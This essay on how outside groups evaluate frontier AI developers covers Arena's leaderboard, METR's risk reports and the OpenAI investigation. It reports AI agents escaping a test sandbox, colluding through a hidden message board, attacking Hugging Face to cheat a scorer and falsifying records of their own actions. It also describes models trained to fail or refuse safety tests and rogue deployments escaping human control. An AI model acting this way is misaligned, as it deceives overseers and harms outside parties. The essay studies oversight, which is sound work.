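Arena rejected the charge of favoritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But such a policy can still mainly benefit large companies, because they have more versions to test. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab using private tests.

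Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The lower figure seems to cover only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

Arena has since improved its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model collects enough new votes after release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

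Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The current policy still lets developers test several versions, with no fixed limit, and withdraw them. Readers therefore can't see how many versions a developer tested and withdrew before one appeared on the leaderboard.

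Arena now sells evaluations to customers that include AI developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Nobody appears to have tested whether paying customers get better scores.

### Safety tests, where a low score may be better

Developers want high scores on both of these benchmarks, but on a test of a model's hacking ability they may prefer a low score, because it is less likely to delay a release. The methods that can raise benchmark scores would also lower hacking scores, though neither benchmark shows how often developers try this.

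If 27 versions of a model can each complete 40% of hacking tasks and each takes a 50-task test, the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the lowest score would be around 26%. A developer that published only this score would make the model look much less dangerous than it is. The remedy is again to retest the chosen version on new tasks and disclose how many versions the developer tried.

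Held-out questions would also be useful in a hacking test. A developer that wanted a low score could train its model to fail or refuse the questions it had seen, so a higher score on the held-out questions would be a reason to investigate. The same pattern is reassuring on FrontierMath, where a developer would want a high score.

A developer may not need any of these tricks to get a low score, because a small computing budget can be enough, as AISI warned. The two o3 results show how much the budget and the choice of version could matter. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous ability, a reader who saw only the 10% score would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could already do with more computing power and a different version of the model. Held-out questions don't prevent this, because a model with too small a budget will do badly on old and new questions alike.

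Arena has added an alignment ranking that covers whether a model takes actions the user didn't request, attributes facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results. If developers can privately test many versions on this ranking, they may find one that really is more honest. But to the extent that the ranking depends on what users notice, they may instead find the version that is best at hiding its failures, and new votes from similar users would not reveal the difference.

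## METR's 2026 risk report on four AI companies

Outsiders can retest a public leaderboard score, but they can check little of what a company does with AI internally. In early 2026, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it assess whether the AI agents used by their own staff could escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the findings and, unusually, describes the concessions METR made to the companies.

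### How the pilot worked

METR (2025) had already planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. Evaluators usually report on a model around the time it is released, when the company's staff may have been using it, or a stronger model, for a while.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast progress was. METR also drew on its own tests of public models, public documents such as system cards, and findings from a separate exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

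METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve or veto the public report. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially harder to stop within months.

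### What a silent exit can hide

Any company could leave the pilot, for any reason and without public notice, until it had approved the release of some of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw unannounced.

This could mislead readers even if everything METR published were true. Suppose, for example, that METR carries out 100 company assessments over several years and finds a serious weakness in 30. Half of the companies with a serious weakness leave. A tenth of the others also leave, perhaps because they are short of staff.

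| | Serious weakness | No serious weakness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Left silently | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Published | 15 | 63 | 78 |

Readers would see a serious weakness in 15 of 78 assessments (19%), when the true figure is 30%. This is the same problem as with the missing antidepressant trials, but here there is no regulator's list to reveal it.

Announcing the exits would help a lot, even if METR gave no reasons. Readers would know that 22 assessments were missing, so the true share had to be between 15% (if none of the 22 had a serious weakness) and 37% (if all of them did).

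There is no evidence that any company left the 2026 pilot. But because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether METR started with four companies or more. For example, METR's website lists Amazon as another company that has helped it pilot risk assessments, but it's unclear whether that refers to this pilot or separate work.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made one very hard to stop. A missing company would matter more for the second finding than for the first. One company with poorly controlled agents is enough to show that a small rogue deployment was plausible somewhere, but the second finding has to hold at every company, and a company where it didn't hold would have had the most reason to leave.

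METR may have needed to offer the exit to get four competitors to take part. If two of them had refused, readers would have learned less about the industry, and the refusals might have been just as selective. As a compromise, METR could let companies leave silently before testing starts but announce any later exit. A company that already knew about its problems could still leave early, but it could not wait to see whether METR found them and then leave silently.

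### Redactions and unflattering claims

The companies could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the report doesn't note where. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about what was important.

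Anthropic had been more open about redactions in its own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026. It marked all five redactions with footnotes, and METR, which had seen the full text, commented publicly on the reasons given. METR found the redactions reasonable overall but thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Marking every cut in the pilot report this way would have shown readers how much was missing, though a mark on a company's section might also have revealed something the company wanted to hide.

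One week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This seems like the least worrying of the terms, because companies are well placed to spot factual errors and METR didn't have to accept their changes. But the companies may be quicker to point out errors that make them look bad than errors in their favor.

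METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of its work from March to June, describes the companies' monitoring systems as "of variable quality" but doesn't rank them. Policymakers can learn that some systems were worse than others, but the company with the worst one faces little public pressure to improve it. A ranking would have created that pressure, but it would also have given the lowest-ranked company a reason to use its silent exit.

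Individual METR staff can't easily fill the gap. METR's partly published confidentiality policy requires them to base comments on AI companies only on public information. It also discourages sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a given capability, except in official communications.

METR's most revealing disclosure is that it sometimes "refrained from making an unflattering claim" because it could not firmly defend the claim and because the claim mattered little to its main findings. Those are good reasons to leave a claim out of any report. Leaving such claims out biases the report only if METR was more willing to keep flattering claims that were equally weak or irrelevant, and METR doesn't say whether it was.

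But METR gives this as an example of how its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the pilot. It says the same need influenced its decisions to offer the silent exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. This is unusually direct evidence that working relationships can influence an AI evaluation, since the evaluator itself reported the influence. It doesn't show how large the effect was, and METR stands by its conclusions.

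### How METR's publication rights changed

METR's terms have improved since its first work with developers, but not steadily.

| Published | Subject | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's first sabotage risk report | Anthropic reviewed METR's critique |
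| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| March and May 2026 | Two more Anthropic risk assessments | Anthropic could veto METR's critiques |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Companies could withhold non-public facts or leave, but not veto the report |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the report |

In the 2023 work, METR tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, and it couldn't train the model further to draw out its abilities. Some people later called this an audit, but METR rejected the label in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explaining that the projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that they would affect a release.

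By 2025 METR was publishing long reports, but OpenAI's review still left gaps in them. Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent the company. Sato said that none of these removals affected the conclusions or tone. Readers can judge from the list what kind of information is missing, but they mostly can't do this with the pilot report.

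Company approval continued after the pilot. A month after publishing it, METR released its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had again required review and approval. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR (2026) says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

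A company that never uses such a right can still influence a report, because evaluators know in advance which sentences might cause a dispute. METR doesn't report softening anything for this reason in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but outsiders couldn't easily check whether it did.

More recent agreements may give METR a stronger position. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

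### Publishing freely about unchecked facts

The right to publish helps less when an evaluator can't check what a company has told it. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, OpenAI assured METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances, said it had not verified them, and assumed they were true.

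METR also relied on OpenAI's information when its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR treated none of its estimates as robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

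A company's assurance can be wrong even if nobody means to deceive. During METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions from people who read the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

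METR had also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether those answers were accurate. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

### METR's rules on money and conflicts

METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff and no payment for its evaluations, so it would lose no fee if a company stopped working with it. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It should therefore also be able to survive from year to year without any single donor's goodwill, although the page doesn't break the sum down by donor.

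Free tokens are the main exception to the rule against company support. METR uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could make METR's work unrelated to that company more expensive.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Some of the remaining conflicts are personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic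 couldn't revoke.

It is fair to hold METR to the same standard as accountants, but METR would have trouble meeting it because the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them often know people who build them. A strict rule could exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators. METR could instead bar staff with close ties to a company from working on that company, as Apollo Research does for staff with financial interests.

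Other critics worry about ties that could push findings the other way. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have faced attacks over their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. Donors who already believe those risks are high might welcome alarming reports, while friendships with developers' staff seem more likely to produce lenient ones. These pressures might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong.

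### Disagreeing with Anthropic in public

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some evidence on whether these relationships stop METR from criticizing a company. In these reviews, Anthropic argues that a risk is low, and METR checks the evidence and reasoning.

The first review, from October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions by a model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests would reveal a model with bad intentions. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR says Anthropic had fixed many of them. A reader who saw only the final review couldn't tell whether issues had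 been removed because Anthropic fixed them or because METR backed down.

METR handled this better in its next review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report as first received and another of Anthropic's revised version, with a list of the two significant and six minor issues METR had dropped. Anyone can check whether the revisions justified dropping them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two major objections. The model might behave well in safety tests because it recognizes them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence that the model was incapable of serious sabotage.

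METR's harshest review, in May 2026, was of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

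Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure, because employees who misread the question and gave too reassuring an answer are not contacted. METR rated this a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

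One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the miscount and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible sign that the model could automate research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence.

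Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews. It did not veto or redact anything in the May review, and in the March review METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout both reviews, that the work was under way. This reduced the risk posed by the veto, because people would have noticed if a review that METR had announced never appeared. In the pilot, by contrast, companies couldn't block the report, but they could leave without anyone noticing.

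These reviews show that METR will criticize a developer's evidence in public and that Anthropic will sometimes allow it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three. It never rated an issue "critical", the label for a problem serious enough to make it disagree significantly with that conclusion. A company has much less reason to veto a review that criticizes its reasoning than one that could delay a product.

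## METR's investigation inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 came closer than METR's reviews of Anthropic to showing how a developer treats an outsider who has very bad news to publish. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

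These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an outside investigation that OpenAI requested. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, joined them as a contractor. METR took no fee, in line with its usual rules.

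### What OpenAI put in and out of scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

These dates excluded two things OpenAI had already described publicly: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. In practice, nearly all the transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) came from July 7 or later.

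METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer could help the company by shifting some of the blame from its models to the test. But the question was also sensible, because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs turned out to be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

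The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions for such investigations. The investigation deferred three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes. They could therefore publish very damaging findings about the models without judging any decision by OpenAI's managers.

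The Decoder summarizes the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, so readers can compare it with the access METR got.

| What METR wants for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, by the third visit |
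| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating it may have been a reasonable precaution, but it limited what anyone could learn about causes. The investigators could only read what the model had already done, and couldn't give it solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated.

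### What changed with each visit

The investigators originally planned a single two-day visit. They began with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI added about 200 and then, late on the last day, provided the full contents of the message board. OpenAI had assembled the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

A set chosen this way can misrepresent proportions. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the search finds 35% of those agents and 8% of the other 500 (both search rates are invented). The set would contain 245 attackers and 40 others, making it 86% attackers when the true share is 58%. This error would make OpenAI's models look worse, so the selection doesn't suggest that the company was protecting itself. Searching for intrusions is also a natural way to start investigating one.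 But a set like this is poorly suited to showing how the whole group worked together.

| Visit | Main evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 285 | Too little about the data to be confident of anything |
| August 5–6 | The same 285, and time to study the full message board | What kinds of messages agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
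| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, about 1,000 of them new | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. With so small a sample, the transcripts could have covered anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the attack messages, so more than half were not covered even at the top of that range. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

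The message board, much like the FDA's files on antidepressants, served as a list for counting what was missing. But OpenAI supplied both the list and the transcripts, and the check couldn't reveal activity missing from both.

On August 3, the investigators asked for broader data but said they could proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them describe the gaps because collecting the data would take substantial time. The investigators wrote in their next draft that the transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to study a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators could link all but one of 100 random messages to an agent in the data.

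OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. That probably gave it a reason to supply more evidence, since the investigators would otherwise have reported publicly that most of it was missing. OpenAI may also have wanted a better analysis for its own report, which drew on theirs.

On the third visit, the investigators corrected some mistakes. They had taken one recurring term for the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified records of their own actions. All the cases they found were small tests. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this behavior, so the discovery was partly due to the extra time rather than the extra data.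 Readers would probably not have heard about the falsification if the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned.

### Using OpenAI's model to read the evidence

Three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts in six days, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

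OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for the investigation. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since that is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it had recently raised. The permissions OpenAI granted would have been harder to replace. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let them use the model without the filters that had at first interfered with their analysis of hacking.

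Sol made many errors. One run omitted a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was "often missing key details".

Such errors could fall in any direction, but Sol also often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could bias the findings. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol look again, it suggested that the first summary may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

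Wijk and colleagues warn that their picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, and that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would make the incident look more alarming. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident they would have caught one.

A model from another company might not have shared Sol's biases, but OpenAI would have had to send its raw transcripts to a competitor. A model with public weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers, though it might have made more mistakes. Even if a different model had summarized only 50 random transcripts and a person had compared the results with Sol's, the investigators would have had some idea of whether Sol was systematically lenient. This would have been a version of Gujarat's back-checks, with an AI model in place of the auditor.

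### Redactions and edits

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. Because almost all the evidence was non-public, OpenAI could remove nearly any finding, though it could not hide that the investigation had taken place. It had broader rights in one earlier project, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of a model with public weights and needed the company's approval for the whole post.

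OpenAI used its redaction right mainly to protect what it considered intellectual property. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context relevant to why the internal model behaved as it did, including details of how the company had trained and used it.

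The investigators calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from the records, then settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking the first figure was too high, so readers can't judge the adjustment. The lower figure fits the results of the message check and is probably about right.

The investigators marked many of the cuts where they occurred and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR's pilot report on four companies was less clear because it didn't show where companies had removed supporting details.

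Readers can see much less of the editing. OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators made corrections and also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Some of these edits surely improved the report, but a change of emphasis can matter even if every fact stays the same, as the conclusions of industry-funded drug trials show. METR had handled this well in March, when it published its review of Anthropic's original sabotage report alongside its review of the revised one. For the OpenAI report, it could have listed the main changes OpenAI requested, leaving out anything confidential.

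OpenAI read several drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before both came out on August 26.

The investigators also disclosed a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. METR had admitted to a similar pressure in its pilot, but the concern here extends to developers in general. The motive is public-spirited, since the public loses if companies investigate themselves in private, but it still gives investigators a reason to write a softer report, and nobody can tell how much it softened this one.

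### How damaging the published report was

The report was critical of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, and that ethical doubts rarely limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The report also shows that OpenAI paused a number of tests in early July to deal with a security problem and restarted them on July 7. Within about a day, agents were again communicating without permission.

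OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection, and he found the investigators' report far more revealing (Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). So the outside investigators told the public a good deal that OpenAI had not, even under restrictive terms.

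These findings are good evidence that OpenAI didn't use its redaction right to remove everything embarrassing about its models. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the investigators had criticized OpenAI's management, because the agreed questions mostly avoided that subject. OpenAI also couldn't have hidden the attack itself, because it had already admitted responsibility and Hugging Face had published its own timeline.

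The investigators praised OpenAI, saying that its staff had been very forthcoming and that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI earned some of this praise, since it could have kept outsiders away and it twice invited the investigators back. But the investigators also hoped that other developers would do the same, which gave them a reason to be generous. The precedent is modest when measured against METR's own list from a month earlier.

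### Objections from outside

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way (reported by Kahn). The comparison is a fair criticism of the system, since government agencies investigate air crashes and the manufacturer doesn't decide which week of evidence they may study. But METR had no legal power and had to choose between a limited investigation and none, so the comparison is less fair to METR.

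Kahn's other questions include why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The investigators attributed the missing logs partly to technical resets and saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts it gave them, but they couldn't explain why some records ended early.

In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking whether the company had restricted the audit. Citing *The New York Times*, he said OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all of the data did come from a single week.

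Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, much of this activity probably came before the period that METR could study, and it doesn't contradict METR's findings about July, but it does make the choice of scope look more important. The investigators noted in a footnote that OpenAI staff had told them the models tended to set up improvised message boards, but they had no mandate to find out how common this was.

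### The October dismissals

On October 1, about five weeks after the report came out, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper reported that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organization (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

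OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

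The three researchers deny wrongdoing in an open letter, and each has described the reason for their dismissal differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

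OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell which rules it thinks the researchers broke or what information was involved. If Korbak gave METR material OpenAI had decided to withhold, the company would have a serious complaint, because the redaction process depends on employees respecting it. If he only answered questions he had been assigned, the dismissal would be a warning to anyone who takes over the role. The public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The three cases may also have little to do with one another.

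The dismissals came too late to have changed the August report. According to Forlini, the researchers said in their letter that they were concerned OpenAI could use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. These accounts contain no evidence that it has done so.

### Why evaluators need safe inside sources

Outside investigators often don't know what to ask for, as the academics who studied Facebook in 2020 discovered. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. It talked with nine researchers, which helped it understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together and what they might leave out.

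A small calculation shows how much frankness can matter. Suppose that three of the nine know about an important set of records that nobody has mentioned, and that each has a 20% chance of bringing it up. The chance that the investigators hear about it is

$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$$

If the employees become more cautious and the chance for each falls to 5%, the investigators hear about it only 14% of the time. This can happen without anyone lying or refusing a request. The numbers are invented and assume that the employees act independently, though they might influence one another. Still, a little extra caution could easily make an investigation miss an important lead.

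Dismissals can have this effect even when they are justified. If OpenAI's remaining staff don't know what the three did wrong, their safest course is to tell outsiders less, even about things the company would have been happy to share. OpenAI could reduce the problem without discussing the individual cases publicly by giving staff a written description of what they may tell an evaluator, naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful disclosures, and promising in the evaluator's contract not to punish employees who follow those rules. An evaluator could also insist on choosing whom to interview and on interviewing them privately, so that managers wouldn't know which employee had mentioned a missing dataset.

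## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An evaluator who works on a developer's premises with access to its internal systems should depend less on what employees happen to mention. In September 2026, a few weeks after the report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in such embedded assessors.

### What the companies promised

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by promising evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment, so evaluators would see much more than a finished model.

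The phrase "employee-like" is vague. Most people would probably take it to include reading internal documents and talking freely with colleagues, but few employees of a large company can see everything. OpenAI points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

OpenAI says the agreements it announced in November fulfill a third promise, its commitments under the White House Accord. The White House had said that AI labs would hire outside auditors by December 31, which a lab could do without giving them access close to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the Accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge when it said it had.

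By October, Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, it has raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

It's hard to tell how much the new access contributed to that finding. In May, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but Anthropic's models had improved by November, so METR might have become more worried anyway. The report is also limited evidence that Anthropic would let METR publish whatever it found, since some investors may be pleased that AI is speeding up the company's research.

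### Who is working inside OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research and METR, which it had worked with before, and with Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

| Assessor | Main question | Time and access | Payment |
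|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Normally charges market rates |
| METR | What misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its own tests miss? | Samples of model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Takes no fee for evaluations |
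| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Its researchers use Goodfire's own software to analyze OpenAI's models | Unclear |

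Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. It is a sensible place to look for misbehavior, because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat more. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, covering the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents.

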